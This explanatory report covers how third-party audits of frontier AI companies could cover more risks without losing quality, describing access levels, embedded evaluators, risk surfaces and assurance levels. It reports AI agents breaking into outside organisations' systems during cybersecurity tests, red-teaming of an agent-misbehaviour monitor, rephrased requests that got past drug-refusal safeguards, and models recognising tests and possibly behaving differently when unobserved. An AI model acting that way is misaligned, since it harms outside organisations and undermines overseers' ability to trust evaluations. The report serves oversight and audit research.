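# Scaling third-party AI audits across more risks without lowering audit quality

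## What a third-party AI audit is and who carries it out

A third-party AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an AI company's systems, practices and claims by a qualified party independent of that company. Most of the interest centres on frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish summaries of the results. Customers, insurers and governments can check very little of this from outside, because the evidence is in confidential documents and in models that only the company can inspect. AI auditing borrows its approach from financial auditing, where investors who cannot easily check a company's accounts themselves usually rely on an independent auditor to examine them and publish an opinion.

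*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes in detail how third-party auditing could work. It gives two reasons not to leave audits to the developer. A developer may not understand the outside risks of what it has built, and the staff who judge whether a model is safe are employed by a firm that wants to release it.

### Audit, evaluation, verification and assessment

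People in the field use the words assessment, evaluation, verification and audit loosely, but Brundage and colleagues distinguish them. *Assessment* is the broadest term and covers any effort, rigorous or informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or an AI company. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures or characterises a property of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim is true. An *audit* is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines the evidence to give other people grounds for confidence.

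Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot give expert help with a cyberattack. An evaluator would give the model a series of hacking problems and count how many it solves. Somebody still has to decide whether the result supports the developer's claim.

Someone asked to verify the claim would instead start with the developer's evidence for it. If that evidence is a test in which the model failed every hard problem, the verifier would rerun the test and check that the tested model is the same one customers use. Before any of this, the developer would have to make the claim precise, for example by specifying what counts as expert help and whether the safeguards are on. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague for anyone to verify.

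An auditor would probably do both jobs and also examine how well the safeguards hold up and whether staff followed the company's own rules when they approved the release. The audit ends in a conclusion with a stated degree of confidence. A professor who spends an afternoon trying to get hacking advice out of a public chatbot and writes up the result has done an assessment but not an audit.

An auditor can usually support only a weaker conclusion than the claim being audited. For a three-week audit in which the auditors could only send the model questions and read its answers, Brundage and colleagues suggest the wording "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This is much weaker than saying the system cannot do so, because the worst behaviour that testers draw out of a model shows only the minimum it can do, and a longer or cleverer attempt might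 draw out more. Brundage and colleagues also propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for telling readers how much confidence such a conclusion deserves.

AI companies tend to talk about "third-party assessments", and they mean something narrower than an audit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines them as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety-relevant abilities and safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of the industry body's member companies, lists three purposes:

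- confirmation, where outsiders check the developer's own tests and reasoning;
- robustness, where they test the same safety claims with methods of their own;
- supplementation, where they lend expertise or extra hands.

An outsider doing supplementation is closer to a contractor than to an auditor, and the forum notes that such work is less about evaluating safety claims. The companies' and the forum's descriptions also focus on the model. A fuller audit also covers the company, including its security and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist by that standard, although they counted a few recent reviews as early examples at the lowest assurance level.

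### How an audit proceeds

No binding standard fixes the steps, but the proposals and the early examples follow roughly the same course.

An audit begins with scoping, in which the auditor and the auditee (the company under audit) agree on the questions and sign a contract that sets out the scope and each side's responsibilities. For the cyberattack claim, they would settle which version of the model to test and whether to assume the attacker is a beginner or a professional. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends designing the whole audit to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims, and OpenAI similarly wants evaluation reports to state which claim the test setup was meant to address. Auditors can also write down their tests and pass marks before they see any results, which makes it harder to explain away an awkward finding. Brundage and colleagues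 add that auditors need the freedom to widen the scope as they go. If the scope is narrow, a company can technically keep its commitments while the serious risk goes unexamined.

The company then arranges access to models, documents and staff, and the auditor gathers evidence by running tests, reading records and interviewing people. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in October 2025, it received confidential evidence from existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

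Auditors then analyze the evidence, and much of this work is checking whether it bears on the claim at all. For example, many hacking tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find hidden text in a practice system. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to ask whether such exercises measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. If they measure only puzzle skill, a low score is weak evidence about what the model could do for a criminal.

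The company sees the auditor's draft before publication and can correct factual errors and supply evidence that the auditor missed. The auditor keeps control of the conclusions and records the company's objections. Sometimes the company also revises its own document. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, received a revised version on 3 March, and then published reviews of both, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) did the same in May for a section on the risks of automating AI research. Readers can compare the two versions to see how the reviewers' opinion changed.

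In the model that Brundage and colleagues propose, the final report covers the audit's scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The company's board gets the full text, and the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much an auditor can find out depends heavily on how much access the company gives. With *black-box* access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, much as a customer does, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another). *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering) or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. *White-box* access lets the auditor examine everything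 inside the model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Each wider kind of access includes the narrower ones.

Brundage and colleagues also list *outside-the-box* access, which covers the material around the model: training data, source code, logs, internal documents, and "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests.

Suppose a black-box tester checks the cyberattack claim by asking the model for help with an attack, and the model refuses. The tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or has it and declines to use it. The difference matters because a criminal might find a way around the refusal. Testing a helpful-only version helps separate the two possibilities. Chain-of-thought access can reveal abilities that the final answers do not show. White-box access allows the deepest technical analysis, but companies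 rarely grant it because it exposes their most valuable secrets to theft. Access to the model cannot reveal whether managers overruled their safety staff, so the auditor also needs records and interviews.

### Who does the work

Small specialist organisations, several of them non-profits, do much of this auditing. METR measures how long and complex a task AI systems can complete on their own, reviews companies' risk reports, and tests the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). Apollo Research focuses on scheming, where a model covertly works against its developers. Transluce builds tools for analysing how AI agents behave and studies problems such as deception and manipulation. SecureBio covers biological risk.

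Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Both have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, with deeper access than most private evaluators get. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems that the developers then addressed before launch, which is some of the better evidence that outside testing helps. They doubt that governments can do most of the work, because most governments struggle to hire and retain enough experts and to keep up with the industry.

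Security firms have experience breaking into systems. One of them, Irregular, has run hacking tests on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's account of its outside cyber evaluations. Other specialists, such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, test whether users can talk a model out of its safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, their work often covers only the individual system and not the controls on the wider platform, such as whether the company would notice an attacker who split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts.

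Accounting firms may begin auditing AI later. They know how to examine sensitive records and internal controls, but they would probably need to partner with AI specialists on the technical tests. Anthropic and OpenAI did not include an accounting firm among the assessors they named in October and November 2026. The closest is Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Faculty's planned work with Anthropic includes model evaluations and adversarial testing.

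None of these groups can examine everything. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety, and for a look at the company's internal incentives, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire subcontractors for the expertise it lacks and to take responsibility for the whole audit.

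### What assessors get in practice

In a survey of practice as of December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same black-box access as ordinary users. The few with early access seldom had more than a few weeks before a launch, and sometimes only days. They worked under one-off confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, the scope and what was published. The deepest trials Brundage and colleagues knew of included some confidential documents, chain-of-thought access, helpful-only models and a single staff interview. Testers also faced tight limits on how many requests they could send, and model updates in the middle of a test invalidated earlier results.

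Access has improved since then, at least for a few organisations. METR has continued to review parts of Anthropic's risk reports, most recently in October and November 2026. Also in October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities.

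The larger change followed an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual test of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It calls for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access to its staff and systems. Apollo was preparing to offer this service, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. In September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "employee-like access".

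The first arrangements appeared in October and November. CNA reported Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of the four have described their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor and company | Subject | Access | Publication |
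|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Narrow scope, the lowest of three planned tiers | Needs Anthropic's approval |
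| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them | Six people for four months, under scoped rules | Public reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential material; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

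The other two OpenAI projects are similar. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts), and that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce describes its contract with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the auditing staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings. Transluce says it will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. But it cannot publish results about models used only internally, so the public will not learn of findings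 that the committee receives about them. This is a real gap, since Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.

Critics say that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects to the narrow scopes and the lack of access to Slack, where employees talk to one another. Apollo's staff must also bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good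 Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but judges that it falls short of the pledge. The critics seem to be right, at least about what Altman's words meant, since Transluce, which signed one of the contracts, states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI's four assessors are all working on roughly the same family of risks, in which models misbehave without being noticed. Lawmakers, customers and insurers also want an outside opinion on cyberattacks, biological weapons, stolen models and harm to users' mental health, among other risks, at every frontier developer and after every major change. A careful examination takes scarce experts weeks or months, and Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even a basic audit costs $300,000 or more. Auditors could cover more risks by examining each one less thoroughly. Their reports might read much the same, but "we found no evidence"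 would be worth less, and the people relying on it would have no easy way to tell. The problem is how to examine more with limited time and money and still reach trustworthy conclusions.

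## What counts as a risk surface and why the number grows

An auditor can measure how much of a company an audit covered by counting *risk surfaces*. A risk surface pairs one kind of harm with one place in a company's systems or practices where it could arise. Help with cyberattacks from a public chatbot is one risk surface, and the same help from a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own) is another, because a criminal would face different safeguards there. An audit's *coverage* is the share of the relevant surfaces that it examines at all. Brundage and colleagues use "surface" more loosely, for any part of a company that could carry risk, but surfaces are easier to count when each is tied to a specific harm.

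A risk surface is narrower than a *risk category*, which is a family of harms, such as misuse, that isn't tied to a particular place. It also differs from a *threat model*, an account of who might cause the harm and how. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modelling as anticipating how various attackers might use frontier AI to do harm and mapping the routes open to them. One surface can need several threat models, since a teenager and a government's hacking unit might misuse the same coding agent in different ways.

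A single test provides only part of the evidence about a risk surface. If the coding agent fails a set of hacking problems, the auditor learns something about its skill but nothing about whether the company would notice a customer trying to use it for an attack. A company can therefore publish dozens of test results and still cover only a handful of surfaces.

A complete list of risk surfaces is hard to write for a general-purpose model. Risk managers usually start from a product's intended use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose systems and assume a system with a narrow purpose. A program that reads X-rays has few uses, but people use a chatbot for almost anything, so the ways it could hurt someone are about as varied.

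### Four kinds of harm and three parts of a company

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, where people use AI to do harm, for example through cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation or weapons development;
- unintended behaviour, where a system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files;
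- information security, which includes the theft or sabotage of models and leaks of research or customer data;
- emergent social phenomena, which are harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues compared their risk categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of harms involving AI. The categories covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with self-driving cars, and those that did little harm, such as invented citations in a book about machine learning. This is decent evidence that the categories cover harms people have already noticed and reported, but much weaker evidence that they cover harms that have not happened yet or that victims do not trace to an AI system. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately leave out "structural"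 risks, such as people gradually losing skills because they rely on AI for analytical work.

Other groupings are possible. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), people commonly sort catastrophic AI risks into three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced hacking; and advanced autonomous behaviour. An auditor using that grouping would count weapons and hacking separately and leave out emotional dependence.

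Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for these harms in three parts of a company. The first is its models and systems, including models still in development and the filters and login checks around each model. The second is its computing hardware. An auditor who knows how much hardware a company has, and how each part is used, is more likely to find a large training run that the company never announced. A company that cannot account for its computing power may not fully understand its own activities, or may be hiding some of them. The third is governance, meaning who makes safety decisions, under what pressures, and what happens after an incident. Staff interviews might reveal that one team habitually cuts corners.

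### What company policies and laws leave out

Auditors often take their list of harms from the company's own safety policy or from the law, and these sources differ in what they include. Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

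| Risk category | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

Only information security is fully included everywhere. An auditor hired just to check compliance with the California law could do that job flawlessly without asking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. The comparison is coarse, though, because "partly" could mean that a policy omits one minor kind of misuse or most kinds.

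*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the safety policies of 12 AI companies. Nine monitor only two to four areas of risk, such as hacking or loss of control. Most companies do not explain why they chose some risks and excluded others, and almost none have a process for finding new kinds of risk. An auditor who only checks whether a company keeps its own promises will therefore usually cover only a few risks, often without knowing why the company chose them.

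### Four errors of examining only part of a company

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. They call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor might examine only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system. Suppose the auditor confirms that the public chatbot has strong safeguards, but nobody outside the company has examined a newer model that its engineers use, which has permission to change the company's own code. Readers of the favourable report may assume that it covers both. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". A frontier developer nearly always runs many systems at once, including early versions for partners and special versions for particular customers.

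An audit can also be wrong because of "configuration drift", where the system changes after the audit. A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing the model itself by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or rewriting its standing instructions. If auditors test a chatbot in March and the company lets it browse the web in April, the March conclusion may no longer hold. The same error can occur on the day of the test if auditors examine a test copy whose settings differ from the version customers use.

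An auditor has to test the assembled system, because parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. An assistant that reads web pages and another that sends email for its user may each be harmless alone, but an assistant that does both could follow hidden instructions on a web page and email the user's private files to a stranger. Testing parts separately can also overstate the risk, because a model with worrying abilities may do little harm behind strong controls.

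The remaining error is to judge a company's security by the protections on its public service. A developer might check every customer's identity, limit how fast customers can send requests and watch for abuse, yet store the model's weights on poorly guarded internal servers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of those protections. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, and suspect there are other cases that are not publicly known.

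All four errors are easy to make because the easiest things to inspect are often not the riskiest. Auditors can correct them by looking at more of the company, which makes the list of risk surfaces longer.

### Counting the surfaces of an invented developer

A made-up example gives a sense of the numbers. Imagine a developer with six systems: a public chatbot, a connection for business customers, a coding agent, a special version for a government agency, an internal research assistant and a model still in training. If each of the four categories of harm could arise in each system, there are

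4 categories × 6 systems = 24 risk surfaces.

Suppose the developer also makes four *material* changes a year, meaning changes large enough to matter to people who rely on the audit. If auditors examined every surface after every change, they would need

24 surfaces × 4 changes = 96 examinations a year.

Now the developer launches a shopping agent and a tutoring app, and a large customer asks about energy use and carbon emissions, which fit none of the four categories. That makes five categories and eight systems, or 40 surfaces and 160 examinations a year. Adding one category and two systems has raised the yearly total by two thirds. The total climbs quickly because the number of surfaces is the number of categories multiplied by the number of systems.

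Four changes a year is a reasonable guess. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites a 2024 estimate that developers make a major model release about every 110 days, or a little over three times a year, and they can make material changes between releases. The other assumptions are less realistic. Some harms can hardly arise in some systems, and few changes affect every system. If each change affected only half the systems, the totals would fall to 48 and 80 examinations, still an increase of two thirds. But the example counts only models and systems, and including data centres and decision-making would raise the totals.

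### How the test environment became a surface

In the summer of 2026, AI companies discovered that their own cybersecurity tests were a risk surface, one that few people would have listed. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of the runs, a Claude model had entered real systems belonging to a total of three outside organisations.

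The models were doing practice hacking exercises in an environment belonging to the security firm Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. In the most serious case, the model took passwords and other credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

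Other developers reported similar incidents. Meta said on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had entered another company's systems during a test, and The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* quotes Irregular as calling it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the public internet in an Irregular test that was supposed to be offline. It also reported a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately turned on internet access.

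Google took longer to disclose its case. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, again in a test by Irregular. Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google made sure the three companies knew but did not tell the public, on the grounds that the model had done no damage.

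Anthropic's first search also missed a set of test runs, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Its staff found these runs while gathering records for a planned review by METR, which is a point in favour of outside review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases as serious.

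Anthropic now says that test environments, including those built by outside firms, increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in. Testers switch off some of a model's usual safeguards to measure what it can do, so a capable model was running with fewer protections than any customer would have encountered. People had understandably overlooked the test environment, since a practice range with only fictional targets can look low-risk, as Anthropic concedes. A source quoted by Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, adds that more capable models need more complex tests, which leave more room for mistakes. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular describes "emerging categories of security incidents" and promises a white paper on running such tests safely.

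A test environment would give the invented developer one more system, with at least one surface for unintended behaviour and another for information security. This slightly complicates the case for more outside testing, since each new tester may bring another environment and more people with access. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, held workshops on this problem and produced a matrix that relates kinds of outside access to the risks they create.

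Researchers' priorities have also expanded. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. It adds a fourth main area to the three in the 2025 edition, on helping society withstand AI failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. It also lists secure infrastructure for evaluations as a research topic and has a companion report on the risks of AI agents. The agenda sets out subjects for research rather than duties for auditors, but lawmakers and customers may well start asking about them.

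### Social impacts that get little scrutiny

Some harms have been recognized for years but still get little attention. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention seven social impacts get: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators.

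The researchers collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, along with 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties. They scored each source on each impact from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation properly). They also interviewed 10 people at organisations that develop models.

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from the method. The researchers searched for third-party papers impact by impact and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so nearly every paper they found gave some detail on the impact. A developer's report, however, scored zero for every impact it left out. The differences among the seven impacts are more informative. Developers and third parties both covered sensitive content the most. Only 8.06% of developers' reports mentioned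 the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and third parties hardly covered the subject either.

Some reporting has got worse. The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025, although the first figure rests on only four models and the second on 11. Companies evidently knew how to report these costs, so difficulty cannot explain the fall. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies prefer not to report on. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

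Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how much electricity a training run used or what it paid its data labellers. To assess those, an outsider needs either disclosure or an auditor's access to the records. Third parties also concentrate on popular models, mostly American ones followed by Chinese ones, and leave others largely unexamined.

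Reuel and colleagues measured how much detail each source reported, not how good the evaluations were, so a high score does not mean that a harm is under control. They also left out the joint safety tests that METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute run with developers, because those tests cover risks such as biological weapons. The study is therefore good evidence that some social impacts are neglected, but it does not show how well anyone covers catastrophic risks.

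### Is the list growing or only getting more finely divided?

A sceptic could reply that much of this growth comes from how people count. The example above treats intentional misuse as one category. Splitting it into cyberattacks, weapons, disinformation, fraud and abusive images would give the invented developer eight categories and 48 surfaces instead of 24, even though the company hadn't changed. A consultant who charges by the surface would have an incentive to keep splitting categories.

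The number of risk surfaces doesn't measure how dangerous a company is or how much work an audit will take. A sensible rule is to count two surfaces separately only if one could be safe while the other is not. By that rule, cyberattacks through a company's chatbot and through its coding agent are two surfaces, because one might have good safeguards and the other poor ones. Two versions of the chatbot that differ only in screen colour count as one surface.

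Even distinct surfaces can share evidence. If the chatbot, the business connection and the coding agent all run on the same model, one careful study of the model's hacking ability is useful for all three, and the auditor can then check the safeguards on each. One safeguard can also protect many surfaces. For example, storing the weights securely makes it harder to get around every product's safeguards by stealing them. The misconfigured tests also support the sceptic, because one thorough inspection of Irregular's environment might have caught the problem for both Anthropic and Meta, and possibly for Google and OpenAI too.

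But some of the growth comes from models improving, rather than from dividing old surfaces more finely. When Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025, it used 40 exercises and a much weaker model. Leaving a test environment connected to the internet would probably have mattered far less then, because the model could do less with the connection. By 2026, the same kind of mistake led to break-ins at real organisations.

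When many surfaces share one safeguard, they can all fail together, and an auditor who tests it badly once will be wrong about all of them. Systems can also interact, as with the assistant that both reads web pages and sends email. Six systems can form 15 pairs, and eight can form 28. Most pairs will be harmless, but somebody has to work out which are not, and there is no agreed way to do it. A later version of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to make models of AI risk comprehensive enough while still capturing how the risks depend on one another.

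## What audit quality is and how it can be checked

Audit quality is the chance that an auditor finds a serious problem that exists, multiplied by the chance that the auditor truthfully reports it once found:

audit quality = chance of finding the problem × chance of reporting it once found.

Finding a problem takes skill, time and access, while reporting it depends mostly on the auditor's independence from the company. Suppose a developer's coding agent has a flaw that lets criminals get around its safeguards. An expert team has an 80% chance of finding the flaw but, if it does, only a 50% chance of reporting it, because it fears losing the client. The quality of its audit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A less skilled team with a 50% chance of finding the flaw and a 95% chance of then reporting it does slightly better, at 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475.

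The formula doesn't count false alarms. An auditor who declared every system dangerous would score a perfect 1, so truthful reporting must also exclude problems that aren't there.

Outsiders can rarely fill in these numbers. To know how often auditors miss problems, somebody has to know which problems were there to find.

### Quality, coverage and favourable results

An audit can have high quality and low coverage. If an auditor examined two of the invented developer's 24 risk surfaces very well, coverage would be about 8%, but readers could trust the report's findings on those two. Another auditor might cover all 24 with a quick test of each and miss nearly every problem.

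A favourable report is not evidence of a good audit, because the company may have no serious problems, or the auditor may have missed them or kept quiet about them. A critical report is little better evidence, since the auditor may have found the obvious faults and missed a dangerous one.

The assurance level is the auditor's own statement of how much confidence the conclusion deserves, and quality has to be judged against that statement. Three weeks of sending questions to a model can be good work if the auditor reliably finds what such a test can find and lists what went unexamined, but the same work would be poor if the report called the whole company safe. An auditor can therefore improve an audit's quality by claiming less, so readers need to know the audit's assurance level as well as its quality.

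### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors already distinguish between two levels of assurance. A review gives *limited assurance*. The accountant mainly asks questions and looks for figures that seem odd, then states that nothing suggested the accounts were wrong. A full audit gives *reasonable assurance*, which is still not a guarantee. The auditor tests the underlying records and states an opinion that the accounts are fair.

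Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), ranging from roughly the standard of a review to one suited to checking compliance with an arms control treaty.

| Level | Duration | Access and methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, chain of thought, some documents and interviews; private tests and limited attacks on safeguards | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
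| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, decision records, interviews across departments; auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything; continuous automated monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties; tampered hardware supplies |
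| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, physical tests of hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Auditors can draw stronger conclusions at each higher level. At AAL-1, they can say only that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability in a few weeks of testing. At AAL-2, they might report that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, they could report that records of computing power show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. At AAL-4, they could confirm that a company had kept to an agreed restriction even if it had tried hard to cheat.

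The levels also differ in how much auditors take on trust. AAL-1 auditors accept most of what the company tells them. AAL-2 auditors gather their own evidence but assume that their samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors still assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. They recommend it anyway as a minimum for frontier AI, partly because the cost rises from hundreds of thousands of dollars at AAL-1 to several million a year at the highest level.

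In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. The embedded projects that began that autumn partly meet the description of AAL-2. METR's work at Anthropic looks closest, since it covers company practices as well as models. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI covers a narrow subject, and Transluce's six-week project is shorter than the minimum duration. Besides having access, an AAL-2 auditor must repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model under audit is the one in use.

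### What makes the underlying tests sound

An audit's conclusion depends on its tests, however high the assurance level. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property people use it to measure. Capture-the-flag exercises, for example, lack construct validity if they measure only skill at puzzles.

The test conditions also have to resemble real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report of test results released with the model, describes automated tests for misbehaviour that were mostly text conversations. In a small pilot, testers instead let the model operate a computer with ordinary office programs, and they found some kinds of misuse that were rare or absent in the text tests. In one case, the model wrote in a spreadsheet detailed instructions for making mustard gas. An auditor who used only text conversations could have reported in good faith that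 the model was safer than it was.

Testers also have to try hard enough to bring out what a model can or will do, which is called *elicitation*. Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests to help make controlled drugs, but it occasionally complied when testers used molecular formulas or wrote the request like an advanced exam question. A tester who tried only plain requests would have concluded that the safeguard worked. Anthropic found the failures with automated testers that worked through about fifty rounds, each time using earlier findings to choose what to try next.

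### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

Before the release of Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage. It also compared how well Opus 4.6 and two earlier Claude models recognised when they were being tested, and the system card reports the results.

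| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test during the interaction | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Correctly picks the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned testing much less often than the earlier models but was better at recognising a test when asked, so an auditor who judged awareness only by what the model wrote would have thought the problem was shrinking. The choice between two conversations is the cleaner measure, because a model that guessed would score 50% on it, whereas a model that called every conversation a test would score 100% on the measure in the last row.

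The institute warned that the model's awareness of being tested complicates the institute's result, and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught. Anthropic also found that the model was often aware of being tested without saying so. It ran some tests while suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test. This approach is promising but requires white-box access, which few outside auditors have.

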